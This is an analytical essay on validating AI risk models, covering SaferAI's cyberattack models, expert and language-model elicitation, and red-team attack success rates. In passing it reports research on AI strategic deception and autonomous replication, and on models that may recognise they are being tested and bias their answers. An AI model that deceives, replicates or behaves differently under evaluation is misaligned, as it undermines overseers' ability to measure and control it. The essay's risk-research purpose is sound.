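# Testing AI risk models against red-team results and real incidents

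## What an AI risk model predicts and what it means to validate one

An AI risk model estimates how often a chain of events involving an AI system leads to harm, how likely each step is, and how large the harm would be. The practice comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers break a possible accident into smaller failures, give each a probability, and combine the probabilities into one figure for the whole plant or spacecraft. Comparable models of advanced AI are recent, and the most developed ones concern cyberattacks. Regulation has created demand for them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to do both risk modelling and risk estimation with "state of the art" methods, and that nobody has settled what those methods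 are.

Suppose an AI risk model estimates a 2% chance per year that criminals using a certain AI system will cause a billion dollars of damage, and a regulator wants to know whether to believe it. A year without such damage would fit an estimate of 0.2% or 6% nearly as well as 2%. Rechecking the arithmetic would not help much either, since the arithmetic is the easy part. To validate the model, someone has to compare the estimate with something outside the model and decide what a match or a mismatch would prove.

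### The risk equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the organisation SaferAI, calculate risk as the product of three terms:

expected harm per year = frequency of starting events × probability that the chain completes × size of the harm

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack on a payment network ten times a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, each given that the previous step succeeded. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. Ten attempts a year give an average of 0.02 completed attacks a year, or one every fifty years, which is about a 2% chance in any year. If a completed attack costs $1 billion, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

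If the criminals now have an AI system that raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected harm becomes $60 million a year. The $40 million increase is the system's uplift. Murray and colleagues also estimate the risk without AI first. They then choose key risk indicators (measurements such as benchmark scores) and ask experts what a given score implies for each term. The experts give a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

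A 2% annual chance of a $1 billion loss and twenty $1 million attacks a year both amount to an expected harm of $20 million a year. One year of decent crime statistics would provide strong evidence for or against the estimate of twenty attacks, but the estimate for the $1 billion loss could be correct even if no such loss occurred for decades.

Multiplying probabilities can also introduce errors. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would get through each of two steps with probability 0.2, and a weak one would always fail. Each step then has an average probability of 0.1, and multiplying the averages gives 0.01. The correct probability of getting through both steps is half of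 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.02, which is twice that estimate. Checking each step separately would not reveal the error, because each average is correct.

Some risk models avoid exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) places likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the failure data needed for a precise probability do not exist. This avoids false precision, but a wide band is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues argue for numbers because a prediction that harm will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome, whereas a predicted tenfold rise that never appears in the yearly loss figures gives a clear reason to review the model.

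### Three quantities that people call risk

People use the phrase "risk estimate" for at least three different quantities, and evidence that suits one can be irrelevant to another.

Some risk estimates describe how often a system misbehaves, such as how many times per million conversations it gives forbidden help or deletes a file it was told to leave alone. Validating such an estimate means comparing it with the number of those acts in real use, divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use the count covers. Developers hold the logs, and a few weeks of them may be enough if the acts are common enough.

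Uplift is how much more a person, such as a novice hacker, can achieve with the system than without it. The natural way to measure it is a randomised trial in which some participants get the system and others do not. Counting the system's outputs does not measure uplift, because the novice may be unable to follow good advice, or might have found the same advice with a search engine anyway.

Harm to society, in money or lives, also depends on factors such as how many attackers there are, whom they target, and how well the targets defend themselves. Only records of actual losses can show whether an estimate of that harm is right, and those records are poor. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. Attacks made wholly without AI are also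 getting harder to identify, so researchers are losing the baseline they need to measure uplift.

Most published figures belong to none of the three. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts at risk estimation largely stop at measuring what a system can do. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output must be in units of likelihood and harm. In the payment-network example, evidence that a system raises the probability of the third step from 0.1 to 0.3 is a finding about capability. That increase triples the expected harm if criminals make ten attempts a year, but has no effect if they make none.

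### Criterion, concurrent and predictive validity

The vocabulary for this kind of checking comes from psychological testing, which much earlier faced the same difficulty that a test produces a score, while the employer or doctor who ordered it cares about something else. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the usual procedure. The investigator gives the test, independently measures the thing of interest (the criterion) in the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The study concerns concurrent validity if the investigator measures the criterion at about the same time as the test, and predictive validity if they measure it some time later.

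A multiple-choice spelling test proposed as a substitute for dictation calls for a concurrent study. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, gives the standard example of a predictive study, which relates scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, to the grades students later earn at college.

An AI risk model's output takes the place of the test score, and the criterion is an outside measurement or event. Comparing an estimate with this month's red-team results is a concurrent check, while comparing an estimate fixed in January with the incidents of the following twelve months is a predictive one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the same terms to benchmarks for AI agents, where the predictive question is whether a score forecasts performance in real deployment. One weakness of the analogy is that a psychologist can correlate scores and grades across thousands of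 students, while a risk modeller may have only a dozen AI systems to compare and, for society-wide harm, a single society.

According to a passage from the professional standards for testing, which the Swiss technical university EPFL reproduces online, concurrent validity "reflects only the status quo at a particular time" and needs a supporting rationale before anyone uses it as a substitute for predictive validity. In AI, the status quo changes quickly. Developers give a system new tools, attackers learn, and defenders patch, so an estimate that matched the evidence in autumn may be out of date by spring.

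The American associations for educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME) jointly publish those standards, now titled *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition, which Bandalos quotes, defines validity as how well evidence and theory back up a particular reading of the scores when someone uses the test for a particular purpose. Under this definition, a risk model can be valid only for particular uses, so each use needs its own validation. Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that an AI risk model good enough for deciding which safeguard to work on first may be inadequate for enforcing a risk limit.

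Other kinds of validity don't require a criterion. Content validity is how well a test samples the whole field it claims to cover. A risk model should likewise include the main routes by which harm could occur. AI risk models often omit some of these, and Jackson and colleagues suggest reading many of the models' outputs as lower bounds. Construct validity is whether a test measures the trait it names, such as anxiety or, in an AI system, deceptiveness. Researchers argue for it by showing that the test agrees with other measures of the same trait and disagrees with measures of different ones. External validity is how well a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it.

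### Calibration and discrimination

Measured against the same criterion, a model can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities or rates match observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well it ranks riskier cases above safer ones, whatever the absolute numbers. In the invented example below, two risk models forecast the share of sessions in which each of four equally used AI systems will break a rule.

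| AI system | Forecast of model A | Forecast of model B | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| Second | 3% | 20% | 2% |
| Third | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| Fourth | 3% | 60% | 6% |

Model A is well calibrated, since 3% of the sessions with a 3% forecast went wrong, but it has no discrimination. Model B ranks the sessions correctly, though all its forecasts are ten times too high.

Which fault is worse depends on what the model is used to decide. If a regulator bans any system that breaks rules in more than 5% of sessions, model A would lead it to approve all four systems, including the one over the limit. Model B would lead it to ban all four, three of them wrongly. But model B would be the useful one for a safety team that only wants to know which system to repair first, since model A would tell the team nothing about that.

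Jackson and colleagues consider it encouraging when two risk models differ widely on annual damage but agree on which interventions do the most good. This seems right for setting priorities, but agreement between models does not establish discrimination, which requires comparing their shared ranking with events. Limits also tend to be absolute. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even an accurate ranking of aircraft cannot show that any of them meets that limit.

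### Back-tests and prospective forecasts

In a back-test, a modeller feeds the model data from before some past date and compares the output with what happened next. This gives an immediate result, but the modeller already knows what happened. Someone choosing attack scenarios "as of 2024" in 2026 is unlikely to leave out a widely reported attack from 2025, even if the numerical inputs are restricted to 2024 data. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models in place of human experts, which makes the problem worse because a language model's training data may include the outcome.

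Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that back-testing is hard even where relevant data exist, because sources differ so much in their estimates of damage. If a model's output is three times the recorded loss, the model or the record may be wrong.

A prospective forecast is a prediction that someone records before the outcome is known and scores afterwards by a rule fixed in advance, so hindsight can't influence the prediction or the rule. The recorded forecast has to include what counts as an event, the period and amount of use it covers, and who will decide doubtful cases. Otherwise, people will argue about the definition instead of the number. Prospective forecasts also take time to test, and when a two-year forecast falls due, the developer may well have withdrawn the system it was about.

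Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a developer reads a forecast that gives a 6% chance of an incident, adds a safeguard, and no incident occurs. The record looks the same as if the forecast had been a false alarm. A forecaster can give two figures, perhaps 6% with the present safeguards and 2% with the new one, but only the figure whose conditions were met can be tested against what happened.

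### Why a red-team result is a proxy

Where serious harm is rare, the nearest available criterion for testing a risk model is usually a red-team exercise, in which people or programs try in a structured way to make a system fail or cause harm. Its result is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test goals that the judges count as successes. This rate may itself be a flawed measure, so it can't by itself establish whether the risk model is right or wrong. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) says that in personnel testing, the meaning of a criterion study depends "first and foremost on the validity and acceptance of the criterion measure itself", and only secondarily on the strength of the correlation.

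A red-team result bears only on the middle term of the risk equation, and usually on just one or two steps within it. It doesn't measure how many people will attempt the attack or how much harm a successful one would do. Even for the steps it covers, the result can overstate or understate a criminal's chance of success, because testers may know the system better than a criminal would, or may have two weeks where a criminal has a year. Jackson and colleagues add that most evaluations take place under simplified conditions, without opponents who adapt, and that an AI system may recognise that it is being tested.

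Scoring is another source of error. Caban collects examples from ordinary benchmarks for AI agents. In one, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. In another, replacing one simulated user with another changed success rates by up to nine percentage points. A red-team exercise with simulated victims and automated judges can have the same faults.

Cronbach and Meehl recognised the general problem that in some situations "the criterion is no more valid than the test". They imagined a researcher checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who had rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Researchers often choose a criterion because it is convenient. Bandalos quotes a psychologist, Jenkins, who had helped the US Navy select combat pilots during the Second World War. Flying skill was an attractive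 criterion because examiners could score it objectively. Judgement and emotional adjustment were arguably at least as important, but they were harder to measure and easy to leave out. An attack success rate is attractive for much the same reason as flying skill.

When a risk model and a red team agree, both may be right, or both may share a mistake. As Caban puts it, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion". They may also agree because the modellers used the red team's results. Murray and colleagues and Wisakanto and colleagues both count red-team results among the evidence that goes into a risk model, and a model fitted to one set of results will naturally match that set. A fair comparison needs results that the modellers have not used.

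Proxies can still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold. It turned out to be far more regular than the sense of touch, and people stopped using touch to judge it. A risk model might likewise start out in rough agreement with red teams and end up the better guide. But people came to trust the thermometer over touch because of independent regularities, such as samples of one substance melting at nearly the same reading every time, and AI risk models have few such regularities to draw on so far.

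### When there is no criterion

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance, describes a dilemma about validation. Nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, yet AI risk models exist to help people avoid those outcomes. Actuaries can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and records of the near misses that might stand in for them are thin. The participants did not resolve the dilemma. Jackson and colleagues answer in part that a risk model need not predict perfectly as long as it helps people decide sensibly under uncertainty. That is a reasonable defence of a model used to order priorities, but it is much weaker when a regulator compares the output with a legal limit, because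 the decision then depends directly on the number.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI system escape its developers' control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They used three of the five kinds of validity in an existing framework: construct, content and external. They left out criterion validity because there is no established gold-standard measure of these properties. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the 19 studies had high external validity, and studies of the most dangerous properties may never reach it, because researchers cannot responsibly recreate the real conditions. The systems studied date from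 mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades are weak evidence about today's AI.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended relying on construct validity when no criterion is adequate. Construct validity can support a claim that a test of deception measures deception. But a risk model has to estimate how many times a year deception will lead to harm, and construct validity cannot provide that estimate.

The dilemma is hardest for catastrophic harm, though even a record with no incidents provides some evidence. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, which is enough to rule out some alarming estimates but not to confirm a low one. Misbehaviour rates and uplift can be measured without a disaster, so Jackson and colleagues propose partial validation, in which researchers test one component of a model and leave the rest. For instance,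 they might compare the predicted gain for novice hackers with the result of a randomised trial. They would need to do this before adding the result to the model, because a result already used as an input cannot serve as a check. In the payment-network example, such a trial could show whether the AI system really raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.3, but the ten attempts a year and the billion dollars would remain as uncertain as before.

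## Agreement among experts and sensitivity checks

Because outcome data are scarce, the people who build AI risk models have mostly checked them by comparing experts' answers and by varying the inputs to see how much the result changes. The most developed example comes from SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and published several such checks with them.

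### How SaferAI built the models

The team first combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations that seemed realistic and likely to benefit from AI, favouring attacks that were already common. The nine range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies spying with malware that keeps changing its own code. Most of the checks concern one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company, encrypts its data, threatens to publish a copy and demands a ransom.

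The models use SaferAI's risk equation, with the frequency of attacks split into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. The other two factors are the probability of success and the damage. To estimate the probability, the team split the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14, such as getting initial access and moving from one machine to another. The models include a stage only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Each stage's probability is the chance of success once the attacker has got through the previous one. The models leave out partial success. If an attacker has to repeat a stage several times, experts must give one probability that covers all the repetitions.

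The third step was to estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. The figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and an expert reviewed each baseline. Good data on how often each stage fails are rare because attackers reveal little about their work, and what they do reveal is usually about successful attacks.

The team considered 24 benchmarks for its key risk indicators and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests skill at deceiving people, which the phishing scenario depends on.

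Experts then estimated the uplift. For each stage, they estimated how likely attackers with full use of an AI system are to succeed if a given benchmark task is the hardest one the system can reliably solve. They answered similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates.

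SaferAI collected the answers using a variant of the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) traces to the research organisation RAND in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and answered again, but did not have to reach agreement.

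The final step combined the experts' answers by drawing repeatedly from their ranges (Monte Carlo simulation). In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. An expert who expects high values for every factor therefore produces some very high totals, which would partly disappear if each run mixed different experts' answers.

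This procedure takes experts weeks or months, so the team used it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented cybersecurity specialists and gave one round of estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The team reported results for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the October 2025 systems raised expected losses above the baseline. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses fell.

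The simulated experts explained the two negative results by saying that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the arithmetic also contributed. For quantities such as damage, they fitted a curve whose mean is (low end + 4 × most likely value + high end) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $7.5 million, which gives a mean of $2 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes attacks worse might raise the most likely value to $1.2 million but give a range of only $0.6 million to $1.8 million. The mean is then $1.2 million, so the expected damage falls by 40% although the expert believes it has risen. Anyone using the negative results would need to know how much of the fall came from this effect.

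### How well the nine experts judged their own uncertainty

Murray and colleagues tested whether the experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they computed the rank correlation between the width of the stated range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with well-informed colleagues has reason to give a wider range, so a high correlation is a good sign. The correlations ranged from 0.08, which indicates almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

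The test compares each expert with the group, not with the truth, so it doesn't measure calibration. If eight experts put a probability at about 30% and a ninth confidently puts it at 60%, the ninth would do badly on this measure even if 60% were correct. The authors acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value.

Other odd estimates look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty, which would mean that a much more capable AI system is no more useful.

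The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They disagreed more about quantities partly because the number of attackers, unlike a probability, is not capped at 1. But an error in a quantity changes the loss estimate proportionally, so if the number of attackers is five times too high, the expected loss is too.

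### Can a reviewer spot a false number?

SaferAI relied on outside experts to review its baselines, so it tested whether one of them would notice a bad estimate (described in the companion methodology paper by Murray and colleagues). The team took a ransomware scenario with 12 probabilities, replaced three of them with false values, and wrote a plausible justification for each false value. They then asked a cybersecurity expert to review the scenario, telling him that some values might be false, but not how many or which ones.

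| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate shown | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the company's machines | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "a little high, too" |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this stage to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values, and each time his view was closer to the original value. The team concluded that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risk, but one reviewer who knew to look for errors is weak evidence for that. He also called two of the values only a little high, although together they would have more than doubled the estimated chance of a successful attack (0.85 × 0.90 is 2.2 times 0.50 × 0.70).

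The published log includes the reviewer's comments on the three altered estimates but not on the nine genuine ones. If he also called several of the genuine estimates too high, his objections to the altered ones would be weaker evidence that he can spot errors. Even a perfect score would show only that he and the team held similar beliefs about ransomware. If both had overestimated how easily criminals gain administrator rights, he would have approved the team's mistaken estimate.

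### Simulated experts

Using language models in place of human experts could cut the time a panel takes from weeks to minutes. SaferAI compared simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimate of the total uplift could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

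Moderate differences can produce a gap of that size because the model multiplies its factors. Suppose the simulated experts give half the human figure for each of three quantities and 6% less for each of seven probabilities. Their total is then about one-twelfth of the human total, since 0.5³ × 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.08. A minority of very high simulation runs also pulled up the humans' average total, which was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual runs.

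The simulated experts also gave some answers that cannot be right. Their instructions said that an AI system able to solve a given task could solve all the easier ones, so estimated uplift should never fall as the tasks get harder, but for some factors it did. The human experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have helped them stay consistent.

Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with panels of two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and traced one large disagreement to the wording of a question. The briefing sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.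 Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that median for the most capable AI systems.

The lower starting figure is 70% below the correct one, which matches the largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison. The same misreading may have affected SaferAI's simulated experts, although they ran on a different language model. Correcting the question was clearly right, but researchers who look for ambiguous wording only where panels disagree will miss any errors that both panels share.

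How closely simulated experts appear to match human experts also depends on which human panel they are compared with. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier SaferAI study in which two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AI help. The two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's simulated experts differed from the first panel by only 5 points, so they must have differed from the second by at least 11.6.

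Lorenz and Fritz ran one test against known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. For the two main models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks, with average errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three, so the panels had been using that information. This is better evidence than agreement with humans, because the actual scores are known. But predicting a benchmark score is very different from predicting how many criminal groups will take up ransomware.

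The ranges were less reliable than the predictions. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Discussion also made the panels look more certain than they had reason to be. In the ransomware study, answers from different invented experts running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task before the experts read a summary of one another's answers, and by 0.5 points afterward. Answers from the same invented expert running on different language models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it, so the final answers of any one panel left out most of the uncertainty.

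Jackson and colleagues are also concerned about circularity, because language models would be estimating the dangers of systems much like themselves. They worry that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. They recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight, but the ransomware comparison shows that human judgements may also need checking.

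### Sensitivity analysis and factor rankings

A sensitivity analysis varies one input across its plausible range and records how much the output changes. In an invented example, criminals attempt an attack ten times a year and succeed 2% of the time, which gives 0.2 successes a year. The experts in this example expect AI to raise the attempts to 20 a year and the success rate to 6%, which gives 1.2 successes a year, six times as many.

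If the experts consider anything from 15 to 25 attempts plausible, the estimate ranges from 0.9 to 1.5 successes a year. If they consider success rates from 2% to 18% plausible, it ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. Learning more about the success rate would therefore improve the estimate more than learning more about the number of attempts. However, this analysis assumes the experts' ranges are right. If the real number of attempts were 200, the researchers would have focused on the wrong factor.

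SaferAI also wanted to know how much each factor contributes to the uplift. In the example, this depends on which change comes first. Doubling the attempts first adds 0.2 successes, and tripling the success rate then adds 0.8. In the opposite order, the success rate adds 0.4 and the attempts add 0.6. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 0.4 for the attempts and 0.6 for the success rate.

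Because its factors multiply, SaferAI did the calculation with logarithms, which makes the order irrelevant. Each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its own increase:

contribution of a factor = ln(value with AI ÷ value without AI)

Attempts double, which contributes ln 2, or 0.69, and the success rate triples, which contributes ln 3, or 1.10. These add up to ln 6, the logarithm of the sixfold increase. On this log scale, attempts account for 39% of the uplift and the success rate for 61%.

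Jackson and colleagues suggest using the stability of such rankings to measure a model's quality when no outcomes are available. If different groups of experts supply the inputs and the factors keep the same order of importance, the model is at least internally coherent. But a ranking can be stable while the totals differ greatly. If a second panel expected 40 attempts and an 18% success rate, the uplift would be 36-fold instead of sixfold, but the shares would still be 39% and 61%. Conversely, if attempts actually rose to 60 and the success rate stayed at 2%, the first panel's total of 1.2 successes would be correct, but its ranking would be wrong.

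In SaferAI's results, no factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any of them. The team also measured how much the spread of possible losses would change if one factor were known exactly. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so a precise value for any one of them would not make the estimates much more reliable.

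Neither agreement among experts nor sensitivity checks can detect a factor that is missing from the model. SaferAI's models assume that defenders do not respond as attackers adopt AI. They have no input for that response, so varying the inputs cannot show how much it matters.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as "illustrative at this time" and warn readers not to treat them as forecasts or to base decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. However, for eight of the nine scenarios, those comparisons depend on simulated experts, and the team could check the simulated experts against a human panel only on the ninth.

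### Would it be better to ask about the outcome directly?

In a forum discussion of SaferAI's work, one critic doubted that splitting an attack into stages improves the estimate. He suggested describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. They can then account for things the models leave out, such as more criminals adopting an attack once it becomes profitable, or companies improving their defences as losses mount. He was also unimpressed that experts found it easier to agree on narrow questions. If they agree about every stage but disagree about the total, he argued, they must disagree about how to combine the stages, and the modeller has hidden that disagreement by choosing one method.

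SaferAI's team replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that older research on expert judgement supports breaking questions down. With a broad question, experts may each imagine a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. A single figure for total damage also does not show defenders which stage to work on. The team conceded that they did not know whether the gain in accuracy on narrow questions remains when the model combines the answers. They would like to use both methods and compare them, but have not had the time, or the money to pay the experts.

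Murray and colleagues had already acknowledged some of the drawbacks in their methodology paper. A detailed model inevitably omits some routes that an expert might have allowed for in a broad estimate, and experts may have different mechanisms in mind when they estimate neighbouring stages. Errors can also compound across stages. If experts overestimate each of seven stages by 10%, the estimate for the whole attack is 95% too high. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but a shared tendency to overestimate would not.

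*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* took the direct approach, asking 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical capabilities. These estimates include whatever the specialists thought relevant, but on their own they do not show which steps between AI system and epidemic account for the fivefold rise.

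The critic seems right that agreement on narrow questions is a poor reason to prefer them. SaferAI has the better case on usefulness, because a defender can act on an estimate for one stage of an attack. The only way to settle the dispute over accuracy is to have experts use both methods on the same question, then score their answers once the outcome is known.

### A model built around a limit

Jackson has also led a different proposal to help regulators tell whether a risk has crossed a limit, which Jackson and colleagues summarise in their workshop paper. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those that directly affect it. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of causes. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but each follows one kind of attack from start to finish. Jackson's proposal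 represents the wider system, including the defenders, and produces the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a set limit. Crossing the limit could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

Including defences addresses one of the gaps in SaferAI's models, but it requires many more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Most of the probabilities would still have to come from experts, with the same problems as before.

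### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Averaging the answers of several experts works well when their errors are independent. Suppose each expert is typically off by about 20 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of nine experts will typically be off by about 7 points. If half of the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as an outdated report they have all read, the average will typically be off by about 15 points, and even a thousand experts would only reduce this to about 14. The shared error also doesn't show up as disagreement, so the panel looks more reliable than it is.

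SaferAI's experts all saw the same baseline figures, answered the same questions about the same two benchmarks, and discussed their answers before giving final ones, so their estimates were not independent. Using language models does not solve this, because they learn from the same kinds of published threat reports that human experts read, and SaferAI gave them the same baselines. If those reports exaggerate how often ransomware attacks succeed, humans and language models will probably both overestimate it, and their agreement will reflect the shared source.

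Murray and colleagues write that comparing two methods cannot rule out that both are wrong, and they hope to test their predictions against attack data and the results of controlled trials. Lorenz and Fritz count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence and give more weight to accuracy where the answers are known.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. When human and simulated experts give totals that differ by a factor of ten, at least one total must be wrong by a factor of three or more, whatever the true figure is. The comparison supports no firmer conclusion about accuracy for the ransomware scenario.

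## Comparing risk estimates with red-team results

A red-team exercise can reveal an error that every expert on a panel shares, because its result depends on what an AI system does, not on what people believe about it. The hard part of comparing that result with a risk model's estimate is making sure both numbers measure the same thing.

### How the check would run

Suppose a risk model gives moderately skilled criminals a 60% chance of getting through one stage of a ransomware attack with the help of a certain AI system. A red team could recruit people of similar skill, give them the system, and count how often they get through that stage on 20 practice networks like those of small companies. SaferAI's stage estimates assume that the attacker has already passed the previous stage, so the recruits would have to start from there too.

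If the red team succeeds on nine of the 20 networks, its success rate is 45%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 68%. That result is consistent with the estimate of 60% but would not be consistent with an estimate of 90%.

This comparison tests calibration, or whether the estimate is at the right level. To test discrimination, or whether the model ranks systems correctly, the team would repeat the exercise with several AI systems. If the risk model's estimates for four systems are 20%, 35%, 50% and 70%, and the red-team rates are 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the model ranks the systems in the same order as the red team, but its estimates are all much higher. The modeller could scale the estimates down, but that would be a mistake if the rates were low only because the testers had two days and real criminals would have had two months.

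### When two rates measure the same thing

In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. They argue that red-team studies often make invalid comparisons, similar to judging a new drug by comparing two-year survival with it to three-year survival without it.

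A red-team success rate and a risk estimate can be compared fairly only if both use the same definition of success, the same population of goals, and the same way of combining repeated attempts. The judge that decides which attempts succeeded also has to be about equally accurate in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote these conditions for comparing systems or attack methods, but the conditions apply equally here.

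Red teams can define success very differently. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the company Scale AI, reports how often AI systems gave forbidden help in response to 1,849 requests. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, did so for 44% of the requests. The rate was below 16% for all the leading closed models and below 1% for two of them. These rates measure how often a system complies, not whether a criminal could use its help to break into anything. Other red teams switch the safeguards off and measure what the system can do. A very capable system with good safeguards would look safe in the first kind of test and dangerous in the second, so a risk modeller has to know whether an estimate is about compliance or capability.

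Red-team success rates also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, all of which were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but an answer to a harmless question should not count as a successful attack.

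Testers also tend to choose harder requests than ordinary users make, which raises the rate above what a developer would see in daily use. A developer can measure that gap with its own logs, as OpenAI has done by comparing rates on hard test prompts with rates in production.

### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the testers reached, not the share of attempts that worked, so it can rise simply because they made more attempts.

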